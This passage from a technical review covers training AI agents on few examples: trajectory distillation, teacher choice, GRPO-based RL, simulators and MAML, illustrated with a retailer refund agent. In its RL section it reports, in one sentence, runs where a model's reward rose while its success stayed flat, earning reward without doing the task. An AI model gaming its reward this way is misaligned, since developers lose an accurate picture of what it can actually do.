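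All three projects are public, and Qwen 3-32B had probably seen their code in pre-training. On private code the gain might be larger, because the student has more to learn, or smaller, because it has less to build on. Shen and colleagues list their lack of private test tasks as a limitation. They also note that their model sometimes calls a tool that existed only in its training harness, an interface problem that can follow fine-tuning.

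Much smaller sets already help. These scores are for general coding trajectories on all of SWE-bench Verified, with the cost of generating them and training on rented graphics cards:

| Trajectories | 0 | 400 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 7,400 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 24.4% | 33.5% | 38.9% | 39.7% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| Cost | – | $75 | $280 | $560 | $1,382 | $2,987 |

The first 400 trajectories added 9 points for $75, and the next 15,600 added 13 points for about $2,900, so a firm can cheaply test whether fine-tuning suits its software by starting with a small set.

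### Whether the trajectories have to be correct

Shen and colleagues compared training sets with different minimum values of $r$, from zero to one, at sizes of up to 7,400 trajectories, and found no significant difference in the students' scores. Their explanation is that even a wrong fix shows how to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, and that correctness may matter more once a model has learned these skills.

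The experiment had only three runs per condition, so it could have missed a modest effect. The test gave $p = 0.066$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the scores differed by up to 2.9 points.

Li and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to collect five trajectories for each of 300 coding issues. They trained a 124-billion-parameter student on all 1,500, solved or not, alongside a fixed body of other data. Independent attempts produced 292 solved trajectories. A more elaborate collection method produced 329, but the student trained on its trajectories gained only 0.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

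Their best method used a separate program to find points in earlier attempts where successes and failures had diverged, or where failures kept repeating. When a new run reached such a point, the program had the agent propose several next steps, tried two of them briefly and continued with the better one. The student gained 2.3 points on Multilingual and 1.6 on Pro over independent attempts. Picking the best five of ten independent attempts gained 0.8 and 0.6. Every run of the better student beat every run of the baseline, which gives $p = 0.05$, the lowest value possible with three runs on each side.

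When the teacher collected trajectories with advice drawn from earlier attempts, and that advice stayed in the training record, the student scored 1.3 points below the baseline on Multilingual and 2.8 below on Pro. One likely reason is that the student learned to rely on advice it did not get in the test. Removing the advice from the record afterwards helped on Pro but hurt on Multilingual. A developer who tells the teacher the refund rule may therefore want to keep the rule in the student's prompt too.

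The retailer should also be careful about applying the finding on correctness to its refund agent. A coding agent can learn general skills from a failed fix, but the refund agent already has the general skills and only needs to learn one rule. A trajectory in which the teacher closes the ticket too early trains the agent to make the same mistake. Such a trajectory may look flawless because the system returned a reference number, so the filter has to check the ledger.

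### Which models make good teachers

The model that is best at the task is a natural choice of teacher. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested this choice with Terminal-Lego, a set of command-line tasks built from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. Four teachers worked in the same harness, and the team kept 8,100 tasks that all four had solved. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on each teacher's trajectories and tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores are in per cent.

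| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per run | Actions preceded by a relevant check | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Students trained on the strongest teacher's trajectories scored lowest, and those trained on the weakest teacher's scored highest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often a teacher inspects a file or folder before acting on it, such as reading a script before running it. The fourth column gives the share of each teacher's actions that follow such an inspection. This share ranks the teachers in the same order as the larger students' scores do.

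The gap between the best and worst 32B students is only about 5 tasks out of 89, so any one comparison is weak evidence, but several others support the same conclusion. In the most convincing one, the team told the teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, to inspect the environment thoroughly before changing anything. The measure rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. The teacher also solved more of the training tasks, 95.4% instead of 88.7%.

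The team also masked the turns in which DeepSeek-V3.2 only looked at something, leaving them in the context but out of the loss. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, perhaps partly because it had fewer turns to learn from (4.4 per run instead of 7.3). When the team masked equal numbers of turns, the student scored 17.2% with the relevant checks masked and 19.1% with random turns masked, a difference of about two tasks. Developers who mask the software's replies should still train on the agent's own commands to read them.

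Students trained on the longest successful DeepSeek runs were slightly weaker than those trained on the shortest successful runs for the same hard tasks. Failed runs had some value, but only for the larger student. Trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs, the 32B model scored 16.1%, about the same as with 8,100 successful Claude runs. The 8B model trained on the same failed runs scored 3.5%, lower than with any of the successful sets.

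Shen and colleagues also found that a teacher's benchmark score poorly predicted how well its students would perform. GLM-4.5-Air and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are similarly capable on SWE-bench Verified, but a student trained on roughly 4,900 GLM trajectories scored 38.5%, against 30.0% for one trained on 4,800 Claude trajectories. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to GLM's longer and more detailed reasoning. Switching to GLM-4.6, a stronger and more expensive teacher, improved students' scores only with large training sets, so there is little reason to pay for it on a small budget.

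The same reasoning applies to people. If the clerk opened the refund's status page and saw "awaiting approval" before leaving the ticket open, the recording would show the student what to check.

### Claims from fewer than a hundred trajectories

In *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"), the best-known study of very small sets, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 78 trajectories. Its score on AgencyBench, a benchmark of long coding and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 trajectories from another dataset gave 47.8%. The team concluded that careful selection matters more than quantity.

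The 78 trajectories covered 60 tasks from the work of developers and researchers and 18 that the team derived from pull requests. Four PhD students worked through each task with GPT-5, starting again until they succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million.

The starting model, GLM-4.5, has 355 billion parameters, and its developers had already trained it for agent work. It scored highest among the untuned models in the comparison. The experiment therefore shows that 78 examples can adjust a capable agent, but it doesn't show that they can turn a model without those abilities into one.

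AgencyBench is also a narrow test. It has only ten tasks, though each has several parts, and it comes from the same research group as the training data. The training queries may also overlap with the benchmark. The paper's example of a user query, building the board game Gomoku, is one of the ten benchmark tasks. Some training queries came from the group's own papers, including one on theory of mind and one on finding datasets, and the benchmark has a task on each subject. This doesn't prove that the model trained on test tasks, but it makes the 28-point gain a poor estimate of what 78 examples would do on unrelated work.

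Gains on other benchmarks were much smaller. On seven tests of tool use, programming and scientific computing, run in the same harness that produced the training data, the average score rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. The paper reports a larger gain because its average includes the AgencyBench scores. Without the harness, the average rose from 48.7% to about 50%, and the score on one customer-service test fell from 52.6% to 49.1%.

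The original GLM-4.5 did worse on these seven tests with the harness than without it, so some of the gain probably came from the model learning to use an unfamiliar harness, which 78 runs could plausibly teach. This would also help explain why the 10,000 trajectories from other projects helped so little, since the 78 came from the harness used in the test.

Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on the same 78 trajectories, which increased its AgencyBench score from 17.0% to 34.3%. The larger GLM-4.5 scored 45.1% without fine-tuning, so on this benchmark switching models raised the score more than fine-tuning the smaller one did.

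## Fine-tuning from the agent's own attempts

An agent with a practice copy of the software can produce its own trajectories, good and bad, and reinforcement learning (RL) uses their scores to train the agent on both. The retailer's agent would attempt invented tickets many times, and a grader would check the ledger after each attempt.

### How an RL update works

1. The current model attempts each task in a batch several times. Random sampling makes the attempts differ.
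2. The grader scores each attempt. Many agent environments give only a pass or a fail at the end of the episode, as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) notes.
3. The training program compares each score with the scores of the other attempts at the same task. The difference is called the advantage.
4. The update makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. The next round starts with new attempts by the updated model.

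The fourth step follows the policy gradient. With $h_t$ again standing for everything in the prompt at step $t$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the model's expected score, and its gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises that score fastest. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the model's own attempts. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $h_t$. SFT moves the weights in this direction for every demonstrated action, while RL multiplies the move by the advantage $\hat{A}$, which is negative for a poor attempt.

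Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes the advantage of an attempt with reward $r$ as

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

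All the actions in an attempt share its advantage. If the refund agent opens an irrelevant page during a successful attempt, the update makes opening that page more likely. This error shrinks over many attempts because the agent also opens the page in failed ones, which is one reason RL needs so many attempts. Ordinary RL also scores each attempt separately, whereas *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sums rewards over several attempts.

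### Why RL needs a good starting model

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that task. The probability of this is $0.98^8$, or about 85%, for a model that succeeds 2% of the time, and $0.8^8$, or about 17%, for one that succeeds 20% of the time. The model also learns nothing from a task it always solves.

| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed results | Attempts per mixed group |
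|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0% | 15% | 54 |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% | 8 |
| 95% | 0% | 66% | 34% | 24 |

Raising the success rate from 2% to 20% therefore cuts the number of attempts needed for each useful group by a factor of more than five. In practice the rate varies between tasks and is near zero for many. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) started with 1,008 coding tasks and kept only the 183 on which attempts included both successes and failures. *RLVE* (2025) generates its own problems and adjusts their difficulty as the model improves, to keep them in the useful range.

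SFT is the usual way to raise the starting success rate. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), every RL run that skipped SFT failed to improve, because the base model rambled and gave no answer the grader could read. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found much the same, and in some of its runs the reward rose while the success rate stayed flat, which means the model earned reward without doing the task. Neither study trained software agents. A current model that already follows instructions may not need SFT to produce readable answers, but it may still need SFT to reach a workable success rate in unfamiliar software.

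### How many tasks and attempts RL takes

Published runs use hundreds or thousands of tasks. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) trained a coding agent on 640 tasks, with 128 attempts per batch (16 at each of 8 tasks). *Agent-World* (2026) used 256 attempts per step and about 5,000 synthetic training examples, after supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 trajectories. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) used 3,768 tasks from 72 repositories. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a robot planner on 384 attempts per round, for a total of 2,304 before reaching the version it reports.

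The retailer's twenty attempts would not fill one of these batches. A practice copy can supply more attempts, but someone still has to write the tickets and pay for the runs. Shen and colleagues estimate that their SFT method costs 26 times less than an RL system that performs equally well.

Some papers report that RL works with very little data, but on narrower problems. *GUI-Eyes* (2026) describes an earlier system, UI-R1, that performed well after RL on 130 mobile samples, but it was trained to predict individual actions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that RL on a single maths or logic example worked only when the model was already strong in the subject.

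### Adapting to a new environment with about eighty tasks

Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the retailer's problem in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*. They took a 4-billion-parameter model that operates graphical interfaces, trained it with SFT on data from other software, and then adapted it to two unfamiliar environments. One was MobileGym, a simulated phone platform, with 83 training tasks and 128 held-out tasks. The other was CUA-Gym-Hub, for computer use, with 80 training tasks and 60 held-out tasks.

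As a stronger model solved each training task, the training program saved snapshots of the running software so later attempts could start from the middle of a task. Restoring a snapshot took about 3 seconds, compared with 11 to 16 seconds to replay ten steps.

Training then had two stages. In the first, the model proposed eight next actions at each snapshot. The team kept the snapshots where the proposals disagreed most, measured by the chance that two of them, picked at random, differ:

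$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is 8 and $n_j$ is the number of proposals for action $j$. A 5–3 split gives 0.54, above the cut-off of 0.45, and a 6–2 split gives 0.43, below it. At the chosen snapshots, a proposal earned a reward of 1 if it matched the stronger model's action. This gives the agent a learning signal even on tasks it cannot yet finish.

The second stage set the length of practice on each task by the agent's success rate in full attempts. Below a quarter, the agent stayed on single steps. Between a quarter and three quarters, it practised from a late snapshot to the end, and the starting point moved earlier as it improved. Above three quarters, it made only two full attempts per round. Starting near the end raises the chance of success, which avoids most of the groups in which every attempt fails.

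The table gives average success rates in per cent over four attempts per task.

| Training | MobileGym, training tasks | MobileGym, held-out | CUA-Gym-Hub, training tasks | CUA-Gym-Hub, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in this environment | 48.8 | 40.8 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| SFT on the stronger model's runs | 81.9 | 48.2 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO, full attempts only | 56.3 | 47.7 | 61.9 | 45.8 |
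| Two-stage RL | 63.9 | 50.2 | 70.0 | 57.9 |

Ordinary GRPO gained nothing on CUA-Gym-Hub's held-out tasks, although the agent could already solve about half of them. On MobileGym, plain SFT gained 7.4 points and the two-stage method gained 9.4. The two-stage method's clearest lead over SFT is 7 points on CUA-Gym-Hub, or 17 more successes in 240 attempts. That lead is promising but not secure, because with only 60 tasks the standard error of each score is between 3 and 6 points.

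The method reached these scores after about 15,700 steps on CUA-Gym-Hub and 37,800 on MobileGym. At 30 steps per ticket, that equals roughly 520 and 1,260 attempts. Chai and colleagues treat any two text entries as the same action, even if the text differs. A refund agent trained this way would get full reward in the first stage for typing the wrong amount, and would have to unlearn this later from the ledger check.

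### Learning from attempts without a grader

Writing a reliable grader can be as hard as building the practice copy. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to learn from an agent's own actions without a grader. Both start from expert demonstrations. At each state in a demonstration, the model, before fine-tuning, proposes a few alternatives to the expert's action, and the program executes each one and records what the software does next.

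The first method, implicit world modelling, trains the agent to predict those consequences. With $s$ for the state, $a$ for the agent's action and $s'$ for the state that followed, it minimises

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

and then applies ordinary SFT on the demonstrations.

The second method, self-reflection, shows the model the result of the expert's action $a^*$ beside the result of its own, and asks it to explain why the expert's was better. The explanation $c$ then becomes part of the training target:

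$$-\sum \log p_\theta(c, a^* \mid s)$$

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, and both methods beat SFT on the demonstrations alone in every case. The table shows success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations only | With world modelling | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
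| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |

World modelling helped most where the software responded predictably, as in WebShop, and self-reflection helped most where the agent had to satisfy several constraints at once. All methods got the same number of training steps on each benchmark, so longer training does not explain the gains.

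The methods also needed fewer demonstrations. On WebShop, an agent with early experience and one eighth of the demonstrations beat an agent trained by SFT on all of them. On ALFWorld, it needed half of them to do so. The agent's own actions compensated for the missing demonstrations, since the recorded alternatives outnumber the demonstrated steps by up to ten to one. Replacing demonstrations with the agent's own actions is worthwhile if the software is a private copy that can return to any state, but impossible on a live system.

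Having a language model write a reason for each of the clerk's clicks may hurt training. In one of the team's controls, the 8B model wrote such reasons without seeing what the alternatives would have done, and its WebShop score after training fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. The reasons may have contained invented facts. It is safer to use the clerk's own reasons, or a model's if it can see what the alternatives would have done.

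These results seem to conflict with NVIDIA's finding that training on tool outputs made its agents worse, but the training setups differed. Zhang and colleagues trained on responses from the same software they tested on, which were mostly short and regular text, and finished with SFT on the actions alone. NVIDIA trained on a mix of long outputs from many kinds of work. A small firm adapting an agent to one system is closer to Zhang and colleagues' setup.

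Early experience records only the immediate result of each action, so, like exploration before the first task, it would miss the retailer's rule about closing tickets. If the model were asked why the clerk left the ticket open, it would have to guess, and it would then learn from that guess during training.

Early experience also helped later RL. On three benchmarks with graders, models trained with early experience still outperformed the SFT-only models after identical GRPO runs. Models that went straight to GRPO without earlier fine-tuning did worst, and their training was unstable. Llama-3.1-8B solved 0% of WebShop tasks before any training, so RL had almost no successes to reinforce.

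### Practising in a simulated environment

If building a practice copy costs too much, a language model can play the part of the software. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, call their version DreamGym. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded runs to reason about an action, describe the next page and decide whether the agent had succeeded. The agent then did RL against this model. In some runs, a short period of RL in the real environment followed. These are the success rates in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO:

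| Where RL took place | Real steps used in RL | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| Simulator only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Starting in the simulator gave better results with a sixteenth of the real interaction, about 500 runs of ten steps. The advantage disappeared with PPO, an older RL method. The same model scored 63.9% on WebShop after the combined training and 64.2% after RL in the real environment alone. The zero in the second row also leaves out the real recordings used to train the simulator. Agents passed 50% on WebShop after training in a simulator built from 10,000 recorded steps.

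A firm with fewer recordings could use a general model as the simulator and show it relevant examples. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a model generates web and phone screens, and one variant retrieves a similar real screen from a small collection before generating the next one. A teacher explores the generated screens to produce trajectories for SFT. Agents trained on these trajectories did better than agents trained on trajectories collected from the real test environments with the same procedure, perhaps because the generated screens were more varied.

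Simulators are least accurate on the hardest part of the refund task, the actions that change the system's state. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tested seven leading models as simulators and found them much less accurate on these actions than on ones that only read something. A simulator that has never seen the retailer's rule would let the agent close the ticket and then treat the refund as complete. RL would reward this mistake and strengthen it with every further round.

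Having a model write the practice software as code with a database avoids some of this, since the program applies its rules consistently. In *Agent World Model* (2026), agents trained in such environments did better than agents trained in language-model simulations. RL on only 10 environments made the agent much worse on outside benchmarks, while RL on 100 brought large gains and RL on 526 brought further gains. A firm that trains on a single copy should expect its agent to lose some skill elsewhere. The database will also enforce the ticket-closing rule only if someone has programmed it in.

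### When to switch from SFT to RL

The arithmetic for groups of eight is valid only if the attempts are independent. After too much SFT, a model makes nearly the same attempt every time, so its eight attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and RL has no differences to learn from.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths for either 2 or 32 passes over the same data, then gave both versions identical RL. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.184 after 2 passes and 0.024 after 32. The longer-trained model scored slightly higher before RL, 10.0% against 9.1% averaged over eight benchmarks, but lower after it, 14.9% against 17.0%. Its weights also moved less during RL, although its gradients were larger.

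There is less evidence for agents. With an 8-billion-parameter model on Tau-Bench, the heavily trained version scored 8 points lower on retail tasks (70.3% against 78.3%) but 4 points higher on airline tasks (19.9% against 16.1%), where the gap amounts to about two tasks. Singhal and colleagues report that long SFT reduced later RL gains in their own training. *OpenWebRL* (2026), a system for training web agents, uses a small SFT set to avoid this.

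The success rate after SFT is a poor guide to when to stop SFT if RL follows. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on maths. In one set of runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. In one case, a model trained for eight passes over the data scored higher after SFT than one trained for two, but lower after RL. Stopping too early also lowered scores, and in most of their experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

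They recommend two other measures:

- **Loss on held-out examples.** This is the prediction error on demonstrations left out of training. When it starts to climb, the model is memorising, and the later gain from RL shrinks. A developer can immediately discard any version that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.
- **Pass@64.** With this many attempts, pass@k also counts what the model can do only occasionally, which RL can then make reliable. Across versions of Llama3-8B trained on different data, ranking by pass@64 had a correlation of 0.94 with the final ranking after RL, against 0.69 for the ordinary success rate.

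Both measures come from maths problems, where an attempt takes little compute. On the retailer's twenty test tickets, pass@64 would take 1,280 episodes for each version being compared, and tickets used to choose a version could no longer serve as the final test. Held-out loss takes almost no compute, but a firm with five demonstrations can hold out few of them, so it would have to compute the loss on trajectories from a teacher.

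Developers can repair some of the damage from training for too long. Liu and colleagues average the weights of the over-trained model equally with those of the original, then reset a few of the most over-confident neurons to their original values. On maths, this raised the average score after RL from 14.9% to 17.5%, slightly above the model that had stopped after two passes. On Tau-Bench, it recovered most of the loss on retail tasks, reaching 77.0%. The repair requires the original model's weights, so it works only with open models.

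## Meta-learning starting weights that fine-tune quickly

Every fine-tuning method described so far takes the starting weights as given. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) instead trains them so that the model adapts quickly to new tasks. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* for curve fitting, image classification and simulated robots. "Model-agnostic" means it works with any model trained by gradient descent, including a language model.

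### The inner step and the outer step

MAML uses gradient descent as the inner loop $U$ in the meta-learning objective given earlier. Take the ticket systems of 100 companies as the training tasks. The inner step adapts the starting weights $\theta$ to company $i$ with an ordinary fine-tuning update on the recordings to learn from:

$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla L_i^{\text{learn}}(\theta)$$

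where $\alpha$ is the inner step size. The outer step changes the starting weights to reduce the total loss of the adapted weights $\theta_i$ on the recordings kept for scoring:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{score}}(\theta_i)$$

where $\beta$ is the outer step size. The starting weights affect the score only through $\theta_i$, so the chain rule gives each company's share of the gradient as

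$$\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{score}}(\theta_i) = (I - \alpha H_i)\; \nabla L_i^{\text{score}}(\theta_i)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the learning loss at $\theta$. Second derivatives appear because the inner step contains a gradient. Moving the starting weights changes where the inner step begins, and $H_i$ accounts for the resulting change in the step's length and direction.

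First-order MAML (FOMAML) drops $H_i$. It computes the gradient at the adapted weights and applies it unchanged to the starting weights, whereas ordinary training computes the gradient at the starting weights. As the inner step size $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\theta_i$ approaches $\theta$, and both MAML and FOMAML approach ordinary training on the pooled tasks.

### A worked example with one weight

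Take a model with a single weight $x$ and two tasks with these losses:

$$L_A = 0.5\,(x-0)^2 \qquad L_B = 1.5\,(x-4)^2$$

The best value of $x$ is 0 for task A and 4 for task B. For simplicity, each task uses the same loss for both learning and scoring, and the inner step size is 0.25.

Joint training minimises $L_A + L_B$ without accounting for adaptation. The gradients are $x$ and $3(x-4)$, which cancel at $x = 3$. This is closer to task B's minimum than to task A's because task B's loss is steeper.

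MAML looks at what is left after one step. On task A, the step moves $x$ to $x - 0.25x = 0.75x$, so three quarters of the distance to the target remains. On task B, it moves $x$ to $x - 0.75(x-4)$, so only a quarter remains. The total loss after adaptation is therefore

$$0.5\,(0.75x)^2 + 1.5\,\big(0.25(x-4)\big)^2$$

which is smallest at $x = 1$. Task B's steepness now counts the other way. One step fixes most of the error on B wherever the model starts, so MAML puts the starting point near A, where adaptation is slow.

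FOMAML adds the gradients $0.75x$ and $0.75(x-4)$, taken at the two adapted points, and they cancel at $x = 2$. The exact method first multiplies each gradient by $1 - \alpha H$, which is 0.75 for task A and 0.25 for task B. Without those factors, FOMAML doesn't account for B adapting three times as fast as A.

| Method | Starting $x$ | Total loss before adaptation | Loss on A after one step | Loss on B after one step | Total after one step |
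|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.531 | 0.094 | 2.625 |
| FOMAML | 2 | 8 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 14 | 0.281 | 0.844 | 1.125 |

Before adaptation, the MAML starting point has the highest loss of the three, 14 compared with 6 for joint training. A tester who compared the models without giving them any data from the new task would therefore pick the wrong one.

The example also shows that a weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of meta-learning. If the jointly trained model fine-tunes with a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.25, its loss after one step falls from 2.625 to 1.5, which closes three quarters of the gap to MAML. Taking more steps also narrows the gap. After ten steps of size 0.25, the total loss is about 0.014 when starting from the jointly trained weights and 0.002 when starting from MAML's, so both nearly solve the tasks. Starting weights matter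 most when data or training steps are so limited that fine-tuning has to stop early.

### What the first experiments found

In the simplest experiment by Finn and colleagues, each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the whole wave from a few points. The meta-learned network could do this from five points, even when they all lay in one half of the range. A network pre-trained on all the waves together could not adapt, because its training tasks had contradictory answers for the same input.

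The same kind of contradiction arises when companies have identical ticket screens but different rules about closing tickets. Pooled training that doesn't identify the company pushes the model towards a compromise between the rules, while MAML favors starting weights that can adapt to either rule from a few examples.

The networks had to sort images into five new classes after seeing one example of each. Pre-training and fine-tuning got 28.9% right, MAML 48.7% and FOMAML 48.1%. With five examples of each class, MAML and FOMAML both got about 63%, and fine-tuning got 49.8%. Dropping the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that the second derivatives matter so little because networks of this type are locally almost linear, so many of them are near zero. Hoppmann and Scholz caution that FOMAML is not guaranteed to converge to the best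 starting point, and in the worked example it stops at 2 instead of 1.

These networks had only a few layers. Unlike them, a language model can adjust to examples in its prompt without updating its weights, so MAML has to improve on a model that already adapts to some extent.

### Two demonstrations per new website

Verma and colleagues ran the main test of this method on agents that operate software. Their framework, AdaptAgent, either meta-learns the weights of an open model or puts a demonstration in the prompt of a proprietary one.

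The open model was CogAgent, an 18-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots. The team drew four tasks for each of the 73 training websites in Mind2Web, or 292 tasks. CogAgent took its inner steps on two of the four, with one update for each action in the demonstrations. The outer step used the other two, one from the same website and one from a different website in the same domain, such as travel. The team used FOMAML because exact second derivatives required too much computation for a model this size, and trained only a rank-20 LoRA adapter.

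The meta-learned model was then fine-tuned on two demonstrations from each new website, or from one website in each new domain, again with one update per action. It got no demonstrations for websites seen in training. The evaluation also included VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks on three simulated websites and grades the final state of the site. Mind2Web counts a task as solved only if every action matches the recording.

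The table shows the share of tasks solved, in per cent.

| Model | Training tasks | Demonstrations from the new site | Familiar websites | New websites | New domains | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogAgent, no further training | 0 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 292 | 0 | 10.43 | 10.10 | 13.28 | 5.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,009 | 0 | 13.36 | 12.42 | 15.20 | 6.43 |
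| FOMAML | 292 | 2 (none on familiar sites) | 11.89 | 16.96 | 19.66 | 8.47 |

The meta-learned agent beat an agent trained by ordinary fine-tuning on 3.4 times as much data in every setting where the meta-learned agent received demonstrations. It lost on familiar websites, where it received none. On new websites it led by 4.5 points, or five or six tasks out of 122. Its similar lead on new domains is more reliable because it covers about 30 tasks out of nearly 700.

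The choice of tasks for the outer step had a smaller effect, again in per cent of tasks solved:

| Source of the two outer-step tasks | New websites | New domains | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same website as the inner step | 17.28 | 18.20 | 9.17 |
| A different website in the same domain | 16.50 | 20.22 | 8.29 |
| One of each (the main version) | 16.96 | 19.66 | 8.47 |

Training that rewards transfer within a website worked best on new websites, and training that rewards transfer between websites worked best on new domains. This fits the theory, because the outer step rewards the kind of generalisation that the developer builds into it. A retailer with one ticket system would want within-website training. But the gap on new websites is only about one task, and part of the evidence on new domains looks unreliable. On three other measures there, the paper reports scores for the same-website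 version and the baseline with 1,009 tasks that are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

### One demonstration in the prompt

For the other arm, the team used GPT-4o in SeeAct, Zheng and colleagues' web harness, with labels on the screenshots marking the clickable elements. They added one demonstration to the prompt, showing a screenshot, the chosen element, the action and any typed text for each step. Success rose from 15.9% to 23.1% on new websites, from 19.9% to 24.1% on new domains and from 18.0% to 23.2% on VisualWebArena. Demonstrations without screenshots helped slightly less, raising success to 22.2% on new websites.

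Ten demonstrations gave 25.7% on new websites, only 2.6 points more than one demonstration. Verma and colleagues say they drew this comparison from a sample of 30 tasks, where each task counts for 3.3 points, so the true gain could be zero or somewhat larger.

The prompted GPT-4o agent solved more tasks than the meta-learned agent in every setting, with half as many demonstrations and no training. GPT-4o was also the stronger model, so this comparison doesn't show whether prompting or meta-learning is the better way to use a demonstration.

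### Whether meta-learning caused the gain

The two fine-tuned baselines had no demonstrations from the new sites, so the meta-learned agent's lead may not come from meta-learning at all.

One of the team's own experiments makes this a serious possibility. Adding a single demonstration to CogAgent's prompt, without any fine-tuning, raised its success on new websites from 2.11% to 9.14%. That 7-point gain is larger than the meta-learned agent's lead over either baseline, and it brought CogAgent close to the 10.10% success rate of a model fine-tuned on 292 tasks.

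The fine-tuned baselines might have gained less from demonstrations, which help an untrained model partly by teaching it the answer format. The baselines had already learned that format. GPT-4o knew the format from its instructions and still gained 7 points, but it may be better than CogAgent at using examples. These results don't show how much of the lead comes from the demonstrations and how much from the meta-learning.

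On the familiar websites, neither agent got demonstrations, so comparing them there is a limited check on the effect of meta-learning alone. The meta-learned agent solved 11.89% of tasks and the ordinarily fine-tuned agent, trained on the same amount of data, solved 10.43%, a difference of two or three tasks. In the worked example, meta-learned weights do worse before adaptation, but here they did not. One explanation is that the inner steps were very small, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. If so, FOMAML would have been close to ordinary fine-tuning, and most of the lead elsewhere would come from the demonstrations.

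Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. Verma and colleagues split the test tasks by the number of actions they require. On new websites, the meta-learned agent solved 43.8% of the short tasks and 10.8% of the medium ones, against 36.5% and 9.0% for the baseline with 292 tasks. Both agents solved less than 1% of the tasks that take ten actions or more. An improvement of about a fifth on short and medium tasks would raise the baseline's average from 10.10% to about 12%, far below the 16.96% in the main results. The prompted agent's figures are also inconsistent, because its reported average on new websites rose by 7.2 points although no group of tasks gained more than 5.1.

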